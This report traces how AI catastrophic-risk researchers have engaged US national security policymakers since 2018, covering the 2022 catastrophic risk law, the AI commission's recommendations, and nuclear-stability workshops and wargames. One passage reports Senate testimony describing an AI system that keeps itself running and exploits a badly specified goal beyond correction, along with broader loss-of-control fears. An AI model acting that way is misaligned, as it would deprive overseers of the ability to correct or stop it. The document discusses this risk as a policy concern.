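# How AI risk researchers have engaged United States national security policymakers since 2018

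## Who makes US national security policy, and why did AI risk researchers approach them?

Since about 2018, researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to inform the people who make national security policy in the United States. Catastrophic risks are risks of harm on a global or civilisational scale, up to human extinction. The policymakers are a loose community of officials, congressional members and staff, military officers, contractors and think tank analysts who shape American defence, intelligence and foreign policy. The researchers' outreach, meaning direct contact as opposed to just publishing research, has included workshops, written comments, fellowships, commissioned studies and private briefings. Much of it took place in private, and most accounts of it come from the people who did it.

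### From a workshop to a law

No single office makes national security policy, so an outsider has to get an idea through several. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is a good example because it dealt with this subject and is documented at almost every stage.

The exception is the first stage, when ideas often surface at think tanks, research institutes that write for government and bring officials and outsiders together. Early in 2018 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, held an invitation-only event on autonomous systems and nuclear stability. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group with a long record on nuclear weapons, held another on technologies that might upset the nuclear balance. Seth Baum, whose small Global Catastrophic Risk Institute took part in both, wrote to supporters that senior defence officials attended the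 CNAS event. Nothing public ties the 2022 act to a workshop like these. *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report on the bill, does not record who proposed it, but cites a 2021 survey of global risks by the Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit.

Congressional staff matter at the next stage because members vote on far more than they can study. Aides read the research, meet the experts and draft the legislation. The committee listed eight aides at the front of its report, including a homeland security director for each party, and a researcher with a proposal would want to reach people in those posts. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, the Democrat who chaired the committee, introduced the bill in June 2022. Six weeks later, the committee approved by voice vote a revised version that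 incorporated drafting advice from the agencies. Two former officials, Carson and Rogers (2022), argued for the bill in a trade press article, *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*. They pointed out that separate agencies already watched for pandemics, asteroids and weapons of mass destruction, but that nobody had ever assessed such risks across the whole government.

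A bill can clear committee and still fail because the full House or Senate does not have time to consider it. Members often attach such bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The NDAA authorises spending by the Department of Defense and on the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons programmes, though separate appropriations bills provide the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), Congress has passed an NDAA for 64 fiscal years in a row, and the latest is 794 pages long. Several defence authorities expire at the end of December, which is why Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026) and most people in Washington call the bill "must-pass". Members offer hundreds of amendments and often adopt them in batches, so a modest provision can pass as part of the bill.

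The armed services committees of the House and Senate write the defence bill. Each takes testimony from military leaders, writes a first draft and amends it in sessions called markups, which the Senate committee generally holds behind closed doors. Members mainly from the same two committees then settle the differences between the chambers' versions. An outsider who wants a sentence in the final law therefore has fairly few people to convince, though elections replace some of them. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reported that the top posts on the defence committees would change hands as a result.

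The catastrophic risk bill passed this way. The Congressional Record (2022) for 11 October includes it in a package of homeland security measures that senators, Portman among them, offered as an amendment to the defence bill. An altered version became law within the NDAA that December. The committee's version had directed the President to set up an interagency committee, with the national security adviser first on the list of members. The U.S. Code instead moves the job from the White House to a department, with the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinating the assessment.

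Homeland Security and FEMA then asked for help from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND, a large policy research organisation, runs for the government. The resulting assessment (RAND, 2024) covered AI alongside asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Congress had asked for a report within a year. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, dates its publication to about the end of October 2024, 22 months after the law passed.

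### The White House, the agencies and the commissions

Much policy is made without going through Congress. In the executive branch, the central body is the National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947 to advise the President on coordinating domestic, foreign and military policy. Its members by law are the President, the Vice President and the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022). The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Director of National Intelligence advise it. "The NSC" usually means the staff under the national security adviser, mostly policy experts on loan from the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, who collect the departments' views and prepare decisions. The adviser needs no Senate confirmation, and neither the adviser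 nor the staff routinely testifies to Congress, so it is hard to find out afterwards who persuaded whom.

Researchers also have fewer officials to approach at the National Security Council than they once did, and some senior officials now hold several posts. In May 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described a plan by President Donald Trump and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to cut the council's staff of 350 by about half and move many of its powers to the State and Defense departments. Rubio formally became national security adviser in September 2026 while remaining Secretary of State, as Curtis (2026) reported in *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*. Two months later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would temporarily run that office in addition to his intelligence and AI duties.

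The Department of Defense buys and deploys weapons and writes the rules for their use. The intelligence agencies assess what rivals can do, and their National Intelligence Council studies trends decades ahead. The State Department negotiates with other countries, and the Commerce Department licenses sensitive exports.

Advisory commissions are temporary bodies of outsiders that study a question and recommend an answer. The leading example for AI is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 and which issued its final report in March 2021. Outside groups may help get such bodies started, as a nuclear example suggests. The NDAA for fiscal 2022 required the Secretary of Defense to charter an independent committee to review the safety of nuclear weapons and of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack,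 support the decision to use nuclear weapons and transmit the order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2022), a non-profit, states that its co-chairs, former senator Sam Nunn and former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, had championed the idea since early 2020. The order of events fits the group's account, but Congress might have acted without its efforts.

### The researchers

The researchers who brought concerns about AI to this community came from a small field. Its better-known centres were at Oxford and Cambridge, with a few non-profits in the United States, and it studied AI alongside other risks such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroids. The same few people sometimes wrote about several of these risks. GCRI's publication list, *Risk & Decision Analysis*, includes a 2016 RAND paper by Anthony Barrett on how the United States and Russia might inadvertently start a nuclear war,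 and a 2017 paper he co-wrote on why experts disagree about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Some researchers saw informing policy as part of their work. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) proposed combining separate lines of research on different catastrophes into one analysis. They described integrated assessment as oriented toward practical problems and often toward public policy. Research on global catastrophic risk has since grown considerably, according to a literature survey by Jehn and colleagues (2024).

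### Two different dangers

Researchers brought two risks to Washington, and it is easy to run them together because both involve AI and both can end in catastrophe.

One reason AI risk researchers approached these policymakers is that military uses of AI could affect strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms in a crisis. It depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to allow it to retaliate. If AI made submarines at sea much easier to find, a country that relies on them might feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them, even if nobody had planned a war. At the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, Baum argued that AI bears on all three legs of the nuclear force: bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security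 Initiative Research Agenda* asks whether AI would reward striking first, whether it would make escalation harder to stop, and how far an enemy could fool a military system with false data. Even a mediocre AI system could create these risks if it were used in the wrong part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

The other danger comes from very capable general systems built by anyone for any purpose, including by companies that have never sold anything to the Pentagon. Researchers often call such systems artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The typical fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) reproduces testimony from 2023 in which Yoshua Bengio,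 a prominent computer scientist, explained to a Senate committee how this could happen. In his account, developers give a system a goal that includes or implies keeping itself running. If they have specified the goal badly and the system is powerful enough to exploit the loophole, the results could be severe, and there may be few chances to correct the mistake.

General systems also raise the problem of deliberate misuse. Four senators warned in 2024 that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use advanced AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. This risk was probably the easiest for national security policymakers to grasp, because it involves an enemy. The Senate report on the 2022 act likewise treated AI as a technology that someone might abuse. The National Intelligence Council had gone a little further in its 2021 forecast, listing "runaway AI" among the existential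 risks in a passage that Carson and Rogers quote.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A defence department can decide by itself to keep AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and can talk to rivals about doing the same, but it has no comparable authority over what a private laboratory trains. Baum found in 2018 that the officials and analysts he met knew of AGI to varying degrees but thought it too far off to deserve their immediate attention. He was content with that, since they had plenty to do about existing AI. Attention has since shifted towards AGI, and RAND now has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. Wasil and Durgin's collection shows that some senators and representatives were discussing AGI in public by 2024. Because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, the collection cannot show how common that view was.

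### Why this audience

The most obvious reason for AI risk researchers to approach the national security policy community was that it buys and uses AI. CNAS's analysts already described automation as heavily used in cyber security and defence. The sums have since grown, and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The money would, however, come through a special budget procedure that House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated". A customer that large can ask for tests and safeguards that a regulator might take years to impose.

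The government also controls exports, which gives it power over companies that sell it nothing. Commerce Department restrictions in effect took the models of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, offline in the summer of 2026, according to an Axios story relayed by the Arabic-language news site El Balad in *نزيف الكفاءات يضرب إدارة ترامب*. The government also negotiates with rivals. If the danger lies partly in countries racing one another, someone has to talk to China, and diplomats and arms control officials have experience talking to adversaries. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledged risks from "unintended issues of control" in the most advanced systems.

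National security officials are also used to taking unlikely events seriously, since they maintain bunkers and plan for the continuity of government. They already have methods for analysing such events. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), working with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, has analysed AI with a heuristic common in national security work, in which risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence. In its cyber example, AI increases the threat by cutting the time, cost and skill an attacker needs. The heuristic fits deliberate attacks better than loss of control, where the threat may be a system that nobody meant to be hostile.

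CNAS (2025) still found technical expertise in advanced AI concentrated in a handful of companies, which lacked expertise in national security. Researchers who knew a little about both subjects could offer policymakers and companies knowledge that each lacked.

### The worry about secrecy and rivalry

The same community could also make matters worse, because its job is to stay ahead of rivals. A defence official who hears that a technology might decide the balance of power and might also escape control may act only on the first claim. Spending and urgency would then increase, and other countries would notice and respond. CNAS's analysts recognised this problem early. They wrote that a race to use AI without concern for safety would harm everyone, and asked how likely a "race to the bottom" was in security applications.

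The other concern was secrecy. AI researchers in 2018 published much of their work openly, so outsiders could check it for flaws. Classified work has fewer such readers, and rivals who cannot see each other's safety measures have reason to assume the worst. CNAS listed the effect of reduced openness on cooperation between countries as a research question but did not answer it. Outreach also had to follow the national security community's customs, with invitation-only workshops and private meetings, which made it difficult for anyone else to judge what the researchers were encouraging.

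People later disagreed about whether it helps at all to present AI risk as a matter of threats and rivals. In 2018, Baum made a more modest case for taking part. Defence officials and analysts were already discussing military AI, and he wanted to observe that conversation and try to steer it towards reducing the risk.

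## What did the first outreach, from 2018 to 2021, consist of?

The best-documented early outreach was by Baum's non-profit, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). It started with the two Washington workshops of early 2018 and continued with a year of conversations in Congress. By September 2020, GCRI and two other organisations were advising the NSCAI in writing, and their requests can be compared with the commission's final report of March 2021.

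### Two workshops and a year of conversations

Tony Barrett, GCRI's director of research, attended the CNAS event, where participants discussed possible arms races in military AI and how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war. Baum spoke at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop on 15 February. Both men had studied nuclear war, and Baum told supporters that Washington's security specialists recognised them as experts in both AI and international security. Their nuclear work probably helped them get invited, since both events were about nuclear stability.

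The contacts with Congress lasted longer. In its review of the year, GCRI (2018) reported many discussions with senior congressional staff about AI and national security, and said it had helped other organisations in its field join them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on such risks or fund that work, GCRI called this a "major outreach initiative". In its public accounts, GCRI names no office, committee or bill.

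GCRI, which did this outreach, had the equivalent of only about 1.5 full-time workers in 2018 and a budget of around $140,000. That budget also supported six research papers, so the conversations with congressional staff must have cost well under $140,000. National security took up most of GCRI's outreach on AI, but Baum also went to a workshop on AI and cyber security at Cambridge, and GCRI was organising contributions to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation. It was also getting to know China specialists, because it thought tension between China and the West could be central to how AI developed.

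GCRI put effort into this in 2018 because policy communities were just starting to pay attention to AI, and it thought the ideas they settled on then could shape their thinking long afterwards, an effect social scientists call path dependence. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons is a good example, though not one GCRI gave. The department wrote in 2012 that commanders should be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Nine years later the commissioners endorsed that wording in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of their final report, so anyone who helped shape the phrase in 2012 influenced the American position for most of a decade.

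Path dependence is also a reason for caution, because bad early advice can last as long as good advice. The argument also suited GCRI's fundraising. Its *2018 Annual Report* (2018) presents the chance to "get in on the ground floor" of AI policy alongside an appeal for $1.5 million. GCRI openly acknowledged that donors had almost always paid it for research, and that it had done more outreach than usual in 2018 partly to show them that it could. It had also come to believe that it could do more about the risks by getting existing research to people who could use it than by doing further research.

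GCRI acknowledged that it could not publicly describe much of what it did. A good deal of the outreach consisted of private conversations, some of which GCRI only hinted at or left out of its review of the year. It offered to tell more in private to people who needed to know. The discretion is understandable, since a congressional aide who finds a conversation written up on a website may not agree to another. But outsiders cannot check what GCRI told the staff or whether the staff agreed.

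That makes it hard to assess GCRI's largest claim about 2018, that its work had a "tangible impact" on the policy conversation, especially by raising concern about harmful unintended consequences of AI. GCRI named no official who changed position and no document that changed as a result. Congress did create the NSCAI that year, with a brief that included the risks of military AI. But GCRI did not claim credit for this in its reviews of the year, and the timing is equally consistent with influence from anyone else who was talking to the same staff.

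### Asking for things that help twice

Baum's hosts in Washington cared about the AI they had or would soon have, while many of his colleagues cared more about AGI. AI experts had been arguing over which deserved attention. In the paper *Reconciliation between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum proposed looking for measures that address both near-term AI and AGI. GCRI reported that its AI outreach in 2018 had largely followed this strategy.

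If a researcher who worries about loss of control persuades the Pentagon to test autonomous drone software for rare but disastrous failures, the drones become safer now. The Pentagon also gains test methods, trained staff and a habit of delaying systems that fail, all of which would be useful if much more capable systems were developed. The researcher does not need to spend the meeting defending a forecast, because the official can approve the tests without having an opinion about AGI.

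Asking only for measures that also help with today's military problems leaves out some measures against loss of control, such as a limit on how capable a system a private company may train. The strategy also presents the future danger as an extension of a familiar one, so officials may conclude that their existing procedures are good enough. Baum accepted the first drawback in 2018 because he saw no clear role for the security community on AGI at that time.

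In March 2019 GCRI took on Jared Brown as special adviser for government affairs. GCRI told its supporters that Brown had recently left the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress and their staff, and that he knew how the government worked on emergency management and homeland security. Baum and Barrett were risk analysts, so they needed this knowledge. Brown's job was to support policy outreach for the whole catastrophic risk field, particularly to the US government.

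No public record describes what Brown did in his first year. GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) mentions neither him nor Congress. It describes conversations about the implications of AI for nuclear weapons, and about the design of an international panel on AI that France and Canada had proposed. By then, GCRI's annual budget had grown to about $250,000. GCRI described itself as less focused on governments than most think tanks, and repeated that it could not report private conversations in full.

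### The commission

The NSCAI gave outsiders a formal way to influence policy. Congress set it up through the NDAA for fiscal 2019 to advise on developing AI for national security and defence. According to the *Preface* to its final report, its brief also included ethical concerns and the potential risks of military use. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Several other commissioners came from large technology companies, including Safra Catz of Oracle and Andy Jassy of Amazon. Jason Matheny was the closest to the catastrophic risk field, since he had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he became director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder.

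The commission started work in the spring of 2019 and published recommendations as it went, because it thought AI was moving too quickly to wait. It released an initial report in July 2019 and interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, with quarterly memorandums in between. Congress put some of the recommendations into the NDAA for fiscal 2021 before the final report was published. This schedule mattered to anyone hoping to influence the commissioners, because they had already decided many questions by the autumn of 2020.

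The commissioners unanimously approved the final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021 (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021). They called it a strategy for winning the AI era. In one of its 16 chapters, NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they urged the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". But the accompanying plan, NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation Blueprint for Action* (2021), also proposes a dialogue with China on emerging technologies, led by the State Department. Defense One (2021) listed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House and $32 billion a year for non-defence research by 2026 among the main proposals.

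*AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021), written for an arms control journal just before the report appeared, described the whole effort as a drive to secure American leadership in a struggle with China and Russia. It also noted the report's warnings about escalation. These are mostly in the chapter on autonomous weapons, where the concerns of the risk researchers and the commission overlapped most.

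### The joint comment of September 2020

The commission invited written comments from the public in May 2020. GCRI replied on 30 September, jointly with two organisations it had worked with in 2018, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a technical research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Their 15-page *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) contains 16 recommendations and lists Brown as the contact.

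The three organisations were writing for people preoccupied with China, and they began by arguing that competition between great powers could not be the only concern of national security. They cited evidence these readers would accept. Covid-19 had killed more than 200,000 Americans by that September, and the Defense Department itself had found that 60 of the 79 installations it examined faced recurrent flooding. Both were examples of serious harm that no enemy intended, as an accident with an AI system would be.

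On AI itself, the comment dealt mainly with accidents and escalation. Automated systems on two sides might react to each other so quickly that they started a conflict before anybody had decided to, which the comment called a "flash war". A rival's AI is also harder to assess than its tanks or ships, so each side may assume the worst and build more. The organisations quoted Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, who had warned in a CNAS paper that complex and opaque new technologies would produce accidents. They agreed that the United States should invest in AI and try to keep its lead, but wanted policymakers to make sure it did not become reckless in doing so.

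The comment reflects Baum's strategy of reconciliation. It mentions AGI in only one recommendation, which is that the intelligence agencies pay more attention to emerging technologies in their long-range forecasts, and to AGI in particular because the risk and uncertainty are so great. Elsewhere it lists ways AI might fail in power grids or in nuclear command, control and communications, including a mismatch between what the system pursues and what people want. That mismatch is at the core of most fears about AGI, but the comment presents it as an engineering hazard in equipment the government already worries about.

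The sharpest disagreement was over speed. The commission had written in its 2019 interim report that there was an ethical imperative to field safe and reliable AI faster, and that technical hurdles must not become an excuse for inaction. The three organisations feared that political and military incentives already favoured haste. They wanted the Defense Department to test for unlikely failures with catastrophic results, such as a major escalation or mass casualties, and to allow quicker reviews only in unusual circumstances. They also wanted outside bodies, such as the Government Accountability Office, to check the testing periodically.

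### What the commission recommended

The table sets six of the comment's recommendations beside the final report. The last column records only whether the two documents agree.

| Joint comment, September 2020 | Final report, March 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts for AI on the National Security Council staff, including at least one senior director, to coordinate the agencies | A Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, with the vice president in the chair | Partly adopted |
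| Incentives in the Defense Department that reward safety practices and penalise people who undermine them | Changes to testing policy, together with a judgement that existing procedures can produce safe and reliable autonomous weapons | Partly adopted |
| More emergency lines between senior officials of rival countries, and new protocols for calming a crisis quickly | Talks on crisis stability and a possible agreement on incidents, but no new emergency line in the chapter on autonomous weapons | Partly adopted |
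| Human oversight of AI systems that partly or fully control highly destructive weapons, nuclear weapons in particular | A public statement that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and pressure on Russia and China to say the same | Adopted for the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Regular dialogues on AI safety with allies, competitors and other states | AI on the agenda of existing talks with Russia, and equivalent talks with China | Adopted |
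| An executive order on autonomous weapons, including a State Department study of possible international limits | No such order in the chapter on autonomous weapons, and opposition to a global ban | Absent |

The commission's White House council would have done some of the coordination the comment asked for, but for a different purpose. The three organisations wanted staff who could, for example, weigh the costs and benefits of export controls or immigration reforms that affected many agencies. The council, as its name suggests, was meant to help the country compete.

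In the chapter on autonomous weapons, NSCAI judged that the Defense Department's existing procedures could ensure safe and reliable systems, and found little evidence that competitors had anything as rigorous. The commissioners proposed improvements to testing in a separate chapter. They and the three organisations could therefore both favour better tests while disagreeing about whether the department's incentives were a problem.

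The commission's proposals on crises are closer to those of the three organisations. It suggested that the United States, Russia and China might negotiate an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, similar to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, to set rules for how military machines behave when they meet. Such an agreement is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the chance of misreading a rival. The commission also proposed "automated escalation tripwires", features that would stop a system from escalating in specified situations unless a person intervened. Both proposals address the "flash war" that worried the three organisations, though those organisations had asked for emergency lines.

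The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* called the recommendation on nuclear weapons one of the commission's most dramatic. The commissioners presented it as an affirmation of existing policy, under which only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. They thought saying so publicly might reassure rivals and encourage them to make the same promise, even though nobody could verify it. Their version was narrower than the comment's because it covered only the decision to use the weapons. The commissioners wanted AI to help with other parts of nuclear command, such as early warning.

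The two sides were furthest apart on autonomous weapons. The three organisations had asked for the State Department to study what international limits, possibly including prohibition, would mean, and for the commission to publish its disagreements if it could not reach a consensus, but they had not endorsed a ban. The commissioners reached a consensus against a global ban because countries had not agreed on a definition of these weapons, because checking compliance would mean letting foreign inspectors read the code, and because they expected that Russia and China would not keep any promise they made. They left open limits on specific types of technology if someone found a way to verify them.

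### Why a match does not prove influence

Five of the six recommendations have some counterpart in the final report, but this is weak evidence that the comment had any effect, because in some cases the commission had the idea first. The comment endorsed several of the commission's earlier proposals, including an expert body to brief security agencies on AI ethics and training in responsible AI for the whole workforce. The commission had also made better testing one of six priorities for research funding in NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), which it published in March, half a year before the comment. On these points, the researchers may simply have been agreeing with the commission.

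Agreement can also come from shared reading. Paul Scharre, a CNAS analyst who writes about autonomous weapons, is the clearest example. The three organisations cited one of his articles for the danger of "flash war", and the commission cited his book on autonomous weapons. For the agreement on incidents, the commission referred readers to a January 2021 CNAS report on confidence-building measures by Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. NSCAI's *Staff List* includes both men among the outside contributors. At a CNAS event the week the final report came out, Scharre mentioned that the Carnegie Corporation of New York had paid for his and Horowitz's work (CNAS 2021). These proposals could therefore have reached the commission without the joint comment.

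The commission's internal records give some idea of who else it was hearing from. It released more than 2,500 pages in response to Freedom of Information Act requests. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has posted one batch, which opens with a heavily redacted memo, NSCAI's *US vs China in AI Research*. The batch also includes emails from the summer of 2019 in which Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, told the commissioners what their staff had been doing.

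By June the commission's staff had been in touch with the think tanks and research organisations CNAS, RAND, the Brookings Institution and the Wilson Center. They had also spoken to the intelligence agencies, the Joint Staff, IARPA, the contractor Booz Allen and the office running Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. By August they had also contacted Google, Raytheon, General Dynamics, the State Department and Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. On the responsible use of AI, the subject closest to the researchers' concerns, the staff had consulted RAND and the Defense Innovation Board about principles, and Brookings, the Wilson Center and the American Psychological Association about bias. Matheny was one of the two commissioners supporting the project on responsible use.

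GCRI, the Future of Life Institute and CHAI do not appear in these emails. This is weak evidence that the commission ignored them, because Bajraktari's lists end with "and many others", the staff kept the full record in a separate spreadsheet, and the emails date from more than a year before the comment. The emails do show that defence agencies, large contractors and established Washington think tanks had the staff's attention while the commission was forming its views. The commission also invited essays through the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, so outsiders without such connections had another way to reach it.

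The emails are more informative about a proposed ban on autonomous weapons. By early September 2019, Work, the deputy chair, was already publicly rebutting the arguments of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A comment a year later asking for an open-minded study of prohibition was unlikely to change his position.

The final report gives little further evidence of whether the joint comment influenced the commission. Its list of contributors does not name Baum, Barrett or Brown, although the commission thanked everyone who had commented, including members of the public. The list does name Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI at the Future of Humanity Institute, so the commission did work with people from the catastrophic risk field. The endnotes to the chapter on autonomous weapons do not cite the comment. The comment also came late, with little time to make a difference. NSCAI's *Draft Final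 Report* (2021) is dated January, less than four months after the comment, and already has a chapter on autonomous weapons under its final title.

On this evidence, CNAS is much more likely than the joint comment to have influenced the chapter on autonomous weapons. GCRI's ideas could still have reached the commission through other people, since Barrett had discussed military AI and nuclear risk at CNAS in 2018 and GCRI had spent that year talking to congressional staff. No public document shows that any of its ideas reached the commission this way.

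## What does expertise in nuclear weapons contribute, and where does it mislead?

A nuclear background can get a researcher invited to meetings, as it probably did for Barrett and Baum in 2018. It also provides concepts that defence officials already use, such as deterrence, escalation and verification. And it offers a precedent, since physicists spent years after 1945 trying to persuade governments to control the bomb. All of this helped people who wanted Washington to take AI risk seriously, but some of it fits AI badly.

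### Getting into the room

A nuclear question can bring AI researchers and officials together, as RAND has documented in detail. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, by RAND researchers Geist and Lohn (2018), describes three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. The second, in San Francisco, brought together prominent AI researchers from companies, universities and non-profits and nuclear weapons experts from the national laboratories. Two weeks later, in Arlington, Virginia, RAND took the results to 15 people, including representatives of the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department's arms control bureau.

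A focus on nuclear weapons gives researchers access to national security meetings but also limits what they can discuss there. *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) summarises a similar meeting at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Participants thought it highly unlikely that any leader would knowingly hand launch authority to a machine. The summary treats the question of whether automated systems will always respond to human preferences as "beyond the scope of the workshop" and leaves it to books and films.

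Geist and Lohn also set superintelligence aside, reasoning that it would either save humanity or destroy it and that nuclear strategy would hardly matter in either case. That was reasonable in a study of nuclear strategy, but an official who learned about AI at these meetings would have heard a lot about missiles and submarines and very little about loss of control.

### How AI could weaken deterrence without launching anything

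Geist and Lohn argue that AI could weaken confidence in a country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after an attack, even if people kept control of every weapon.

Their argument starts with how countries hide nuclear missiles. Accurate weapons have long been able to destroy missiles in fixed silos, so the United States, Russia and China put some of theirs on submarines or mobile launchers, which survive because they are hard to find. Finding them means combining data from many sensors and picking out a target from the clutter, and machine learning might do this much better than older software. In the late 1980s, an American research project had already tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles.

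A country that fears its launchers are no longer hidden can respond in several ways, most of them dangerous. It can keep its forces on high alert, ready to fire before an incoming attack lands, or build new weapons that are harder to stop. In a crisis, it may also fire early. Geist and Lohn think accurate conventional weapons would increase the danger, because a threat to use them against missile silos is more believable than a threat to use nuclear ones.

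The tracking system could have these effects even if it doesn't work, as long as the rival believes it might. Geist and Lohn suggest that a nearly effective system could be more dangerous than one that already works. They cite a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russian state television revealed in 2015. It was designed to carry a huge warhead to the American coast, and they interpret it as insurance against an American first strike. The example shows that fear of a rival's technology can change what a country builds, but Moscow was also worried about missile defence, so it is hard to say how much of that fear was about AI.

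Lohn and Geist (2018) made the same case to a wider audience in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Participants in their own workshops had disagreed about it. In San Francisco, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on systems that generate fake data, disagreed because its members thought that most machine learning is inherently easy to fool, so a country could use the same techniques to hide its launchers. If they are right, better AI might not change the balance between hiding and finding much. But a government would still have to trust its own decoys, which it could not easily test against a rival's secret system.

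Analysts also disagree about how much of deterrence theory still applies. The participants at Livermore thought that no near-term use of AI changed its basic logic, while *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that existing theories no longer apply. A RAND study for the Air Force found that a single technology typically enables a failure of deterrence but is not the main cause. RAND's researchers expected the greatest danger where several technologies together aggravated older sources of conflict. That seems the most useful warning for anyone briefing officials on AI, because it directs attention to the crisis in which AI would be used.

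### A wargame with fast machines

RAND simulated one such crisis in a wargame published in 2020. In *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the lead author, Yuna Wong, explained that the game was set in a future where China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous weapons. Her team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate equally fast.

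The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published an account of the moves. China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States launched a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, with little effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, while China watched. On its AI's advice, China then blockaded a single Japanese port with one destroyer. The Americans could not understand why. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.

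Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that". China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China then declared victory.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation in its wargame, although people made the decision to sink a submarine. Misunderstanding seems, from RAND's account, to have done at least as much harm as speed. The Americans could not interpret a move that an algorithm had suggested, and China may have thought that attacking unmanned targets carried little risk.

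The foundation also relays RAND's comparison of the two sides, in which the risk of escalation is lower when people make the decisions and machines are at the front than when the roles are reversed. People have time to think, and losing a drone does not require retaliation. Japan and the United States had mostly chosen the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China. A Pentagon planner could therefore read the game as a warning about automation or as a reason to automate faster.

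RAND called the study exploratory, and it dealt with a conventional war. Wargames normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables, as a contributor to War on the Rocks has pointed out, and different players might have stopped at the blockade. Such games are better for finding possible outcomes than for measuring how likely they are. RAND advised assessing whether new weapons and operating concepts could cause escalation before fielding them, which is advice a defence department knows how to act on.

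### Putting numbers on a false alarm

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) instead tried to break the probability of nuclear war into parts. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios. In six of them, GCRI told its supporters, a state starts a nuclear war on purpose. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack and launches what it thinks is retaliation. The paper also lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the Second World War, the only one that did.

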